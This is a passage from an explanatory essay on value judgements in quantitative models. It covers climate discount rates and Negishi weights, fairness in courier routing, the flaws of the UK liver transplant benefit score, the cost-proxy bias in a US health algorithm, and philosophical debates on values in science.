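A high η gives much more weight to poorer people, who are the people alive now as long as the economy grows. Someone who cares a great deal about inequality therefore has a reason to do less for the future. This reasoning assumes that the people whom climate change harms will be richer than people today. In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015) divided the regions of one climate-economy model into income groups. They found that if the poor in each region suffer most of the damage, the best carbon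 price could change as much as it does between Stern's discounting and Nordhaus's.

### Markets or ethics

One way to choose the discount rate is to use the market rate of return. If investments earn 5.5 per cent a year after inflation, $4.7 billion invested today will grow to $1,000 billion in a century. Spending $100 billion now to prevent a $1,000 billion loss in a century would then be wasteful, because a much smaller fund could compensate for it. This argument is strong if somebody sets up the fund, nobody spends it on anything else for a hundred years, and the money reaches the people who were harmed. Otherwise the compensation is only hypothetical, like the payment that Ana could have made to Ben.

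Market choices are also the wrong basis for weighing one generation against another, according to Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*. They show how people trade off the present and the future within their own lives, and people who have not been born yet cannot take part in markets.

There are also many market rates to choose from. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, found that inflation-protected government bonds yielded between 1.7 and 2.2 per cent in June 2026. At 2 per cent, the fund would have to start with $138 billion, and the $100 billion programme would be worthwhile after all. Riskier investments pay more, so anyone who uses a market rate still has to judge which investment resembles the project.

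Ethical argument doesn't produce a single figure either. Freeman and Groom report that some views of welfare require ρ to be zero, that others allow it to be higher, and that good estimates of what the public thinks are scarce. They kept the existing British figure of 0.5 per cent. Some rules drop ρ altogether and give extra weight to worse-off people, whatever their generation. *Priority for the worse off and the social cost of carbon* compared one of these rules with the usual discounted sum.

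The two approaches can still give similar rates. Freeman and Groom put η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5 per cent, took off half a point for the risk of rare economic disasters, and arrived at 1.875 per cent. Bond yields implied about 2 per cent, and Freeman and Groom recommended 2 per cent for a risk-free project. The agreement is reassuring, but it partly reflects the timing, since bond yields and the government's risk-free rate had been far apart in recent years.

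### The rates governments use

In 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which officials use to appraise British public projects, sets a discount rate of 3.5 per cent above inflation for short-term proposals. This is the sum of 0.5 per cent for ρ, 2 per cent for growth with η = 1, and 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe. The rate falls to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5 per cent after that. The rate for health benefits is 1.5 per cent, which leaves out the growth term because a year of good health is not worth less to richer people.

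In June 2026 Freeman and Groom recommended cutting the main discount rate to 3 per cent, the sum of the 2 per cent risk-free rate and 1 per cent for the risk of a typical project. They proposed 1.5 per cent for projects such as pandemic preparation, which bring the greatest benefits when society is doing worst. They also recommended using the same value, 1.25, for inequality between generations and within them. The British government currently uses 1 between generations and 1.3 within them, so the weight it gives an extra pound to a poorer person depends on whether the richer person is a contemporary or a descendant.

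American discount rates have recently gone up. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing regulations, had a default rate of 2 per cent, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that this fell gradually to 1.1 per cent for distant effects. Cordes (2026), who peer-reviewed that version, recounts that the government rescinded it in January 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that an executive order brought back the 2003 version, with rates of 3 per cent for effects on consumption and 7 per cent for effects on investment.

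Other federal decisions have their own rates. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) reinstated the 1992 guidance for public programmes, which has a standard rate of 7 per cent. For planning water projects, the rate is 3.25 per cent (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026, *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning*). In March, the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) published rates that cover leasing and cost-effectiveness studies but not regulation or public investment.

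| Discount rate | Present value of a $1,000 billion loss in 100 years |
| --- | --- |
| Stern, 1.4% | $249 billion |
| US regulation, 2023 version, 2% and falling | over $138 billion |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal, 3% and falling | $78 billion |
| US regulation, 2003 version, 3% | $52 billion |
| British guidance, 3.5% and falling | $51 billion |
| Nordhaus, 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| US regulation, 2003 version, 7% | $1.2 billion |

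An American agency that reports results at both 3 and 7 per cent therefore gives two answers that differ by a factor of 45. Freeman and Groom want British officials to use one rate for each level of risk and length of project, and to stop testing others. That would prevent departments from choosing a rate to favour a project, but it would also hide how much the result depends on the rate. As a partial remedy, they want officials to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits of projects that affect several generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

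### Rich regions and poor regions

Discounting for growth assumes that an extra pound is worth less to a richer person. The same assumption affects climate-economy models that divide the world into regions with very different incomes. Modellers wanted a carbon price from these models, but if such a model maximises total welfare and permits transfers, the best plan is to move income from rich regions to poor ones until everyone has the same.

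Many of them prevented this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. The modeller first runs the model with no trade or transfers between regions, then weights each region by the inverse of the welfare an extra dollar would bring there. When the model is rerun with these weights fixed, an extra dollar counts the same everywhere, so moving money between regions no longer raises the weighted total. If η = 1, the weights are proportional to income, and the welfare of someone in a region with $50,000 a head counts 25 times as much as that of someone in a region with $2,000. If η = 2, it counts 625 times as much.

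Stanton objects that the weights freeze the present distribution of income between regions. The resulting policy is optimal only if redistribution cannot and will not happen, although foreign aid already redistributes some income. She also finds the models inconsistent, because they count a dollar as worth less to rich people in the future, which is a reason to delay cutting emissions, but not to rich people in other countries today. Modellers usually describe the weights in technical language, such as "equalising the shadow price of capital", so most people who use the results probably don't know about them.

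Modellers had practical reasons for using the weights. They considered large transfers politically unrealistic, and they wanted the same carbon price everywhere, which reduces emissions at the lowest monetary cost. One group that Stanton quotes feared that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Nordhaus, whose regional model RICE uses them, has replied that the calculation simulates competitive markets. He wrote that if the existing distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties".

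The reply describes the mathematics fairly, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the resulting carbon price is the one governments ought to adopt. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) shows that the political argument is also weaker than it looks. A modeller who thinks transfers are impossible can forbid them with a constraint and still give everyone's welfare equal weight. Negishi weights instead put that judgement about feasibility into the objective, where it looks like a judgement about whose welfare matters.

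Lang compared equal weights with Negishi weights in RICE. With equal weights, no transfers and a single global carbon price, the best price in 2025 was about 15 per cent higher than with Negishi weights. When prices could differ between rich and poor regions, rich regions paid more, poor regions paid less, and total emissions over time were 21 per cent lower. Equal weights raise a uniform price only if poorer countries would prefer a higher one, because those countries bear the cost of cutting emissions as well as the damage from climate change. In RICE the result depends mainly on Africa, which has the highest damages and the fastest population growth, and whose preferred price is more than twice that of the United States.

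Stanton suggests several remedies, including publishing results with and without the weights. Another is to add up money instead of welfare, which would at least be consistent, because a dollar would count the same for rich and poor in every region and period.

### School closures and courier routes

Modellers can also report some effects separately for each group instead of combining them into a single total. Nearly every country closed its schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, and models of infection helped governments decide. An objective that counts only illness and deaths gives no weight to lost schooling. Much of the protection may go to older people and others at high risk from the virus, while children miss school. Silva, Del Valle and Plank (2025), in *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy*, propose comparing the illness avoided with the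 school days missed in each age group. They acknowledge that choosing the groups and the measures also requires value judgements. The comparison shows a minister which age groups would benefit from closing schools and which would lose out, but it doesn't determine whether to close them.

Silva and colleagues also warn that the period a model covers may be too short. Closing schools may only delay some infections until after the model's last day, and the harm from lost education may appear years later. A model that stops after a year gives everything after that year a weight of zero, which is a steeper discount than any in the table above. They suggest running the model for longer, simulating what happens when schools reopen, and reporting how many people could still catch the disease at the end.

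Standard routing software minimises total distance. Señoritas Courier, a bicycle delivery cooperative in São Paulo, pays its riders by distance, so uneven routes mean uneven incomes. *Development of a Bio-Inspired Routing Algorithm According to Values of Solidarity* (Gonçalves, Cruz and Attux, 2026) describes how the researchers worked with the cooperative's members on a different objective. They added penalties for exceeding each rider's own limits on weight, volume and distance, and another that grew with the difference between riders' routes. They adjusted the sizes of the penalties until members were satisfied with the routes.

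They tested three versions on one real job with two riders and nine addresses, running each version 1,000 times. With two riders, the standard deviation they report is half the difference between the route lengths, so the delivery distances below can be calculated from their averages. The total also includes riding to and from home.

| Score | Total distance | Runs that broke a limit | Longer delivery route | Shorter delivery route |
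| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance only | 62.1 km | 41% | 24 km | 8 km |
| Distance and riders' limits | 68.7 km | 0% | 19 km | 14 km |
| Distance, limits and balance | 72.7 km | 0% | 19 km | 17 km |

The final version adds 17 per cent to the total distance, but only part of that increase comes from making the routes fairer. Many of the shortest plans required riders to do more than they could, so the cooperative could not have used them. Compared with plans that stay within the riders' limits, balancing the routes added only about 6 per cent.

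Balancing also made the shorter route about three kilometres longer and left the longer one almost unchanged. The cooperative had a good reason to want equal distances, because its members had decided to pay by the kilometre, so one rider would earn more at almost no loss to the other. At a company that paid a fixed daily wage, the same change would make one rider work harder without easing the other's work. A penalty on differences cannot distinguish between distance as income and distance as effort. If the penalty is large enough, it can even favour a plan that is worse for everyone, which the alpha-fair rules never do.

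## What happens when the quantity optimised is a stand-in for the goal?

A rule for weighing people against one another needs a measure of how well each would do. This is usually a proxy, because nobody can measure welfare or health directly. Dantzig knew by dinner time that the dry weight of food was a poor proxy for feeling full. The British health service ranks patients for donated livers by a proxy for the years of life each would gain. Patients had described that proxy's main flaw before the scheme began, but it became widely known only in the scheme's sixth year.

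### Three goals for a donated liver

The 2024/25 *Liver Transplantation Report* from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, records 781 people on the UK waiting list. Until 2018, the organisation usually offered a liver to one of seven transplant centres according to region, and the centre chose the patient who seemed to need it most. Since 20 March 2018, under the National Liver Offering Scheme, a computer has scored adult patients across the country, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

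The ranking determines only some transplants. Patients who need a liver within days are offered one first, and livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to a nearby centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records about 6,600 transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025, of which about 2,400 went to patients selected by the score.

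The designers considered three goals, and the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, sets out the case for and against each. Allocating by need, as most countries do, gives the liver to the sickest patient. This keeps deaths on the waiting list low and is easy to understand, but the sickest patients may not live as long after the operation. Allocating by utility gives the liver to whoever will live longest with it, but this leaves the sickest to die and depends on a prediction that doctors find difficult. Allocating by benefit gives the liver to the patient whose life it would extend most. This is a compromise between the other two, and the charity considers it the hardest to check.

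In an invented example, three patients match the same liver, and each would live exactly as long as the table says.

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Years gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Sam | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Tess | 8 | 15 | 7 |

Need selects Ruth, utility selects Tess and benefit selects Sam.

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group began comparing allocation systems in November 2013, looking for the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later it recommended allocating livers by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* also notes that Britain judges its schemes by survival from registration. That standard is sensible because a scheme judged only on survival after the operation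 could look good by letting the sickest patients die before they receive a transplant.

The evidence came from simulations reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received each liver if livers were offered by need, utility or benefit, using records of patients whose data they had not used to build either model. Offering by benefit led to the fewest deaths and the most years of life in the simulations.

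### Five years instead of a lifetime

The scheme measures benefit with the Transplant Benefit Score, which it calculates afresh for every liver from 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor:

TBS = ∫ S₁(t) dt − ∫ S₀(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 5 years

Here S₁(t) is the predicted chance that the patient is still alive at time t after receiving this liver, and S₀(t) is the chance without a transplant. Each integral is the average number of days the patient would live within the next five years, so it can be at most 1,826 and leaves out anything that happens after the fifth year.

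The cap changes the result for the three invented patients. Ruth now gains 4.5 years, Sam gains 3, and Tess gains nothing because she would live all five years without a transplant. The liver goes to Ruth, and ranking the three by score gives the same order as ranking them by need.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, say the developers used five years because they had data for that length of follow-up but not for longer. NHS Blood and Transplant built the original model of survival after a transplant on patients from 2006 to 2012. When the working group started in 2013, even the earliest of these patients had been followed for only about seven years.

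NHS Blood and Transplant did have some evidence about later years. Its *Organ Specific Report Liver* (2015) put survival among adults who had joined the list for a planned first transplant at 68 per cent after five years and 57 per cent after ten. So more than four-fifths of those who survived five years lived at least five more. These figures show that much of the benefit of a transplant came after the period the score would count. They don't prove that a ten-year model was feasible, because one national percentage is much easier to estimate than a prediction tailored to 22 characteristics.

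A patient group pointed this out through official channels in 2015. "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", it wrote, because a younger patient who dies usually loses more years of life. It added that a long wait particularly harms people starting careers and families. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the warning had no effect.

The reason for the cap weakened with time. By 2021, when NHS Blood and Transplant was preparing to update the score, the patients from 2006 to 2012 had at least eight years of possible follow-up. But its paper on the update's methods still defined the score by five-year survival.

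### The arithmetic of age

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had learned by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver transplant. When she asked the health service to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She used an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team to work out how the score treated people her age.

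A group of researchers that also included Harrison examined the effect of age in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. They took the ages and blood tests of 1,808 people whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, and filled in the other characteristics with representative synthetic data. They then calculated what the score would predict. Younger and older patients were equally ill, with a median of 56 in both groups on the standard British measure of liver disease. The table gives the median predictions.

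| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Difference between these medians | 712 | 1,336 |
| Median score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences is not the difference between two medians.)

Older patients score almost twice as high, and about 96 per cent of the gap comes from the waiting-list model. The predictions without a transplant differ by 598 days, while the predictions with one differ by only 26.

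Because of the cap, survival after the operation has little effect on the score. In the 2015 report, adults had a four-in-five chance of surviving five years after a planned transplant. If deaths are spread evenly over that time, the average patient lives for 4.5 of the five years. Raising the chance to nine in ten would be a great medical achievement, but it would lift the average only to 4.75 years and add about 90 days to the score. Differences in predicted survival without a transplant can change the score by well over 1,000 days. The score is therefore mainly a measure of need, close to 1,600 minus the number of days the patient would live without a new liver.

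Even with a perfect operation, the typical younger patient would score lower than most older patients. Someone expected to live 861 days without a transplant could score at most 965 (1,826 minus 861), while three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that for people under 45 it was "impossible" to score high enough for priority, however ill they were. In the Edinburgh figures, though, a quarter of the patients aged 25 to 49 scored above 1,095, which put them ahead of some older patients. Many in that age group would still have had to become extremely ill before an offer was likely. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list.

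Waiting times changed in line with these figures. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, drawing on a BBC report, says that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than people over 60. It gives the gap under the scheme as 156 days in one place and over 200 in another, perhaps because the age bands differ.

### Would a longer horizon reverse the ranking?

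The median scores differ by 611 days, or about 1.7 years. A typical younger patient would therefore make up the difference if a transplant gave them 1.7 more years after the fifth year than it gave a typical older patient. That seems likely when one patient is 35 and the other 65, but liver disease and its treatment also shorten the lives of younger patients.

*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, published in January 2026, compared patients with and without transplants over a longer period. The survival gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those over 70. On these figures, a longer horizon would remove most of the advantage that 60-year-olds have without giving 40-year-olds much of one, and the youngest adults would still rank below people in their fifties.

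The comparison is limited in three ways. It stops counting at a fixed date, so it understates the gains of people who live longest. Doctors choose who gets a transplant, so the two groups may have differed in health from the start. People who have liver disease in their twenties also often have different diseases from people who develop it at 60.

*Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a 2026 paper that develops a newer statistical method for the same problem, still estimates the benefit of a transplant over only three years. To predict further ahead, researchers have to either extrapolate or rely on patients who had their operations long ago, when surgery and drugs were different. So a five-year prediction may well be more accurate than a longer one, even though five-year survival matters less than long-term survival.

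### When cancer appeared to prolong life

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), drew attention to another fault in the scheme, which affected people with liver cancer. If two patients were identical except that one had cancer, the score predicted that the one with cancer would live longer on the waiting list. A longer predicted life without a transplant means a lower score, and patients with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years.

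Narayanan and colleagues suggest how this could have happened. The developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different data sources, and the cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable on its own, because the absurdity appears only when somebody enters the same patient's details into both. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (the most common cancer that starts in the liver) avoids the problem by using a single model for everyone.

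The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers agreed in November 2019 to review these patients' access. The organisation replaced the estimates in the score on 4 October 2022, almost three years later.

That correction did not fix the age problem. The cancer error was factual, like the entry for vinegar in Dantzig's food table, and newer data and better estimates could fix it. The prediction that younger patients would live longer than older ones without a transplant may have been roughly correct. Making it more accurate could not solve the age problem, because the score did not count any years after the fifth.

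### The case for the scheme

The scheme's defenders point first to a fall in deaths. Allen and colleagues, two of whose four named authors work for NHS Blood and Transplant, compared patients before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, survival measured from the day of joining the list rose, and survival after the operation was no worse. The Edinburgh researchers, who criticise the age effect, accept that short-term deaths on the list fell and add that the death rate became similar across age groups. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations that want the score changed, also accepts that fewer people have died waiting.

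Later results are more mixed. In October 2025 the organisation's own review of the first 90 months reported the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for surgery after joining the list. Within a year of joining, it was 10 to 11 per cent in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent since. Within two years, it was 12 to 14 per cent before and has been 9 to 14 per cent since. Survival a year after the operation has not changed significantly. The best years have been much better than any before 2018, but some have been no better than under the old system. The pandemic may explain the bad years, since four of the seven centres stopped adult transplants for a time in the winter of 2020–21.

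A comparison of before and after also can't separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes. Pooling patients nationally helps people in regions that used to have long queues, whatever formula ranks them. More recently, surgeons have started to use machines that pump warm blood through the organs of donors whose hearts have stopped. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that 39 per cent of the livers offered from such donors led to a transplant in the first half of 2025/26, up from 17 per cent in 2019/20. Those extra livers would have reduced deaths under any ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the scheme's early success came from national pooling and a better estimate of who was about to die. The arithmetic above supports this, since estimating need is most of what the score does.

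There is also a good moral argument for putting need first. Someone with 263 days left may not be alive when the next suitable liver arrives, while the younger patient, with 861 days, may get several more chances, so passing them over today is not the same as refusing them a transplant. But the argument depends on the prediction of 861 days being accurate, and the Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may make such predictions unreliable.

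Others object to how critics framed the dispute. In a comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht pointed out that the old system also used a statistical rule, and that any shortage forces somebody to set priorities. He added that the alternative score favoured by some critics has its own problems with cancer patients. In *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a reply to the letter about cancer, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) called transplantation "a zero-sum game" in which any change harms one patient to help another. Recht also cites their medical explanation for part of the pattern: young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and the cancer tends to return after an early transplant.

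A rule should be judged by whether the people who lose out are the ones its goal implies. Every rule has losers, so their existence doesn't prove a fault, but it doesn't justify the rule either, since ranking patients by surname could be defended in the same way. If the designers had announced that they were putting the sickest first, a 30-year-old passed over for someone closer to death would at least have had an honest explanation. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page says that the scheme should increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers as well as reduce deaths on the list. If a scheme with that aim disadvantages any age group, one would expect it to be older patients.

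The monitoring figures could not have revealed this problem, because they count deaths within two years of joining the list and within one year of the operation. A patient who dies on the list at 30 adds one death to the total, as does a patient who dies at 65, although the younger patient may have lost far more years of life.

### The review

In 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme with patients and the public. The seven patient organisations asked it to look beyond five years, now that more data existed, and to count quality of life, which a measure of survival leaves out. "I wasn't living; I was existing," wrote one patient who had waited over three years.

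The omission affects the ranking because the score subtracts the days a patient would live without a transplant, and counts a day spent too exhausted to leave the sofa the same as a good day. Suppose each day without a transplant counted half as much as a day with one. Using the Edinburgh medians, the younger patient's figure would rise from 712 to about 1,140 and the older patient's from 1,336 to about 1,470. The gap would shrink by almost half without any change to the five-year cap. The factor of a half is invented, and choosing a real one would be a difficult value judgement, but using a factor of one, as the present score does, is also a value judgement.

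The review committee presented draft recommendations to patients on 23 September 2025, according to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025). The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. Its response, PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of 29 September, describes the main proposals in the draft:

- a score based on need, which would include quality of life and other clinical factors as well as the standard measure of liver disease
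- an end to the use of age as an "unadjusted variable"
- extra points for patients whose diagnosis puts them at a disadvantage, with cancer and the rarer conditions brought into the same system
- an appeals process, to be introduced at once
- a calculator that shows patients their own scores, and a design that the organisation can adjust quickly.

The committee was proposing to change the goal as well as the formula. The existing score already mostly measures need, so moving to an explicit need score may change the order of patients less than the new name suggests. How the score handles age would change the order more. In the Edinburgh data, younger and older patients with equally severe disease would score about the same on the standard measure, which does not include age.

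Narayanan and colleagues object to simply dropping age from a benefit score, and would rather collect better data or require recipients' ages to match an agreed balance. Their objection makes sense if the goal is still to gain as many years of life as possible. A score that ignored age would be the same for a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same test results, but it would still not count the thirtieth year after a transplant. Ignoring age may be right if the goal is to treat equally sick people equally.

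By December 2025 the committee had finished its work, and Derek Manas, the organisation's medical director for transplantation, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-written both the letter about cancer and the study of age. The allocation policy that took effect that October still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. PSC Support had reason to press for speed, since the draft review recorded that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

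### Cost in place of sickness

Narayanan and colleagues recommend an earlier American case as the classic account of the harm a wrong target can do. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost seems a reasonable proxy, because sick people generally cost more to treat.

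The researchers compared the program's scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Scores that predicted cost correctly therefore understated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'. If equally sick Black and white patients had qualified at the same rate, the Black share of those selected automatically would have risen from 18 to 47 per cent.

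The researchers then trained new versions on the same inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 27 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The program's manufacturer also tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

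Race was not among the program's inputs, so checking them for discrimination would have found nothing wrong. The liver score does use age, but its inputs are also its best-documented part. The British allocation policy tabulates all 22 characteristics, while the paragraphs that define the score refer to "expected survival" without mentioning five years. Both models could predict their targets well and still rank people badly. The people they ranked too low were those for whom the target and the goal differed most: younger patients with decades ahead of them, and Black patients on whose illnesses the health system spent less.

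A better target can still be hard to measure. The count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so a patient who seldom sees a doctor can look healthier than they are. Quality of life posed a similar problem for the British review, because nobody has yet validated a way of measuring it for ranking patients on the liver list.

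## Can a modeller leave the ethics to whoever uses the model?

The people who built the liver score could argue that its ethics were never their job. They estimated how long patients would live, and the health service decided what to do with the estimates. Many analysts see their work this way, and Dantzig's colleague Fulkerson assumed that one solves models for others to follow. *Ethics outside, within, or beyond OR models?* (Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove, 2002), where "OR" means operations research, compares this position with two alternatives.

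### Outside, within or beyond the model

Suppose a company is choosing between two ways to power a factory. The cheaper supply costs £100 million over its life and emits 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The cleaner one costs £120 million and emits 200,000 tonnes.

An analyst who keeps ethics outside the model minimises cost, recommends the cheaper supply and leaves the company to decide whether the emissions matter. The main attraction is scientific legitimacy, because anyone with the same data and assumptions will get the same answer, and people can agree on the cost even if they disagree about the climate. There is also a moral argument for this restraint. Culyer (2014), in *Health economists and social value judgments*, accuses scientists of two immoral acts: using their expertise to give their own values a false authority, and bypassing legitimate routes such as votes and open procedures.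 These analysts still have duties. Contributors to a 1994 book on the ethics of modelling, cited by Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove, broadly agreed that modellers should be honest, use accurate data and tell users what a model cannot do.

Physical laws are the same everywhere, but people's values vary over time and from place to place, and they affect what people decide. A method that excludes values treats them as less legitimate than the numbers. An analyst who answers a question about a plan's effects by saying that the model is objective may be refusing responsibility.

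An analyst can put ethics within the model by turning values into objectives, constraints or weights. Here the analyst could add a charge for every tonne emitted, and any charge above £100 a tonne would make the cleaner supply the best option. The operations researcher Jean-Pierre Brans proposed going further by having independent experts choose a separate set of ethical weights. This approach lets a value change the answer, and the analyst has to talk to the client to measure the weights. But somebody must choose the experts, who may not agree. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove also worry that a manager could choose the weights to fit a decision already made, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Leaving weights out gives little protection against this, though, since the bus manager did the same thing with an ordinary constraint.

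Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove lean towards ethics beyond the model, which addresses ethics in the process around the model. The analyst keeps the cost model as objective as possible and presents it, with its assumptions and known omissions, to a group that discusses the options and ranks them without numbers. If the group ranks another option above the cheapest, the analyst reports a dilemma, and the company has to choose and answer for its choice. The group might also conclude that nobody can calculate some of the environmental damage, and recommend more research before anyone acts. The analyst should take the lead in naming what the model omits, having learned this by building it.

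The drawback is that the process often produces no answer. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove call their proposal exploratory and ask for case studies, but do not supply one. Their plain model also needs an objective, so somebody has to choose cost as that objective.

### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers have long argued about a similar division of labour in science. Under the value-free ideal, moral and political values may influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers, but not how scientists draw conclusions from evidence. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces the ideal to philosophers who wanted to keep science out of the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. They separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, and held that justification should rest only on reason and evidence.

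The classic objection comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. A scientist's job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Scientists therefore make value judgements as scientists, not only as citizens. Rudner's examples are a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. Anyone would want much stronger evidence before declaring the drug safe than before approving the buckles.

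Decision theory makes this precise. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A the harm from accepting it if it is false, and R the harm from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it does less harm on average if

p > A / (A + R)

If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the probability that the drug is safe must be above 99.9 per cent to justify selling it. If selling faulty buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, an 80 per cent probability that the buckles are sound is enough.

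The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that the scientist can report p and leave acceptance to whoever has to act. This is attractive because only A and R in the formula depend on values. A scientist who announced that a vaccine was safe would have to pick one standard of proof, even though a doctor treating children and a vet treating animals may need different ones.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, which requires another value judgement. This is the weakest part of his case, because a person can be 90 per cent confident of something without accepting any further claim about that confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.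 This defence relies on the form in which scientists must communicate and on the difference between private and public decisions. Suppose an adviser is around 90 per cent confident, and the official form offers "likely" and "very likely", with the boundary at 90. The adviser has to pick one, and so has reason to ask which mistake would be worse.

Douglas's best-known reply concerns the work scientists do before they have a probability to report. Three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who worries more about missing a poison than about raising a false alarm has a reason to count the borderline cases. The p that a statistician later calculates already reflects such choices. Inductive risk is the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and Douglas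 thinks scientists have to manage it throughout their work.

Douglas allows values an indirect role in science, helping to decide how much evidence is enough, but not a direct role as a reason for believing a claim. Harvard and Winsberg (2024), in *‘Managing values’ in health economics modelling*, show how hard it is to apply this distinction to LEAP, a simulation of asthma in Canada. Its builders want to know whether air filters would be worth their cost over 16 years, which depends partly on smoke from future wildfires that climate models cannot predict adequately. The modellers could let future fires range from milder to worse than in the past, either to show the uncertainty honestly or to make the filters look like poor value in many scenarios. They could instead assume that fires will get steadily worse, either out of prudence or as a favour to a company that makes filters. The equations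 would be the same whatever the motive, so a reader could not tell which role values had played.

Harvard and Winsberg separate inferential decisions, about which claims to endorse, from representational decisions, about how to depict something well enough for the model's purpose. Jeffrey's advice applies to endorsing the claim that filters are good value, but it doesn't help modellers decide how to depict the fires, because no depiction of them is simply true. Modellers also cannot easily solve this problem by disclosing their values. Winsberg and Harvard argue in their book that modelling involves too many interlocking choices for anyone to say which values influenced which choice.

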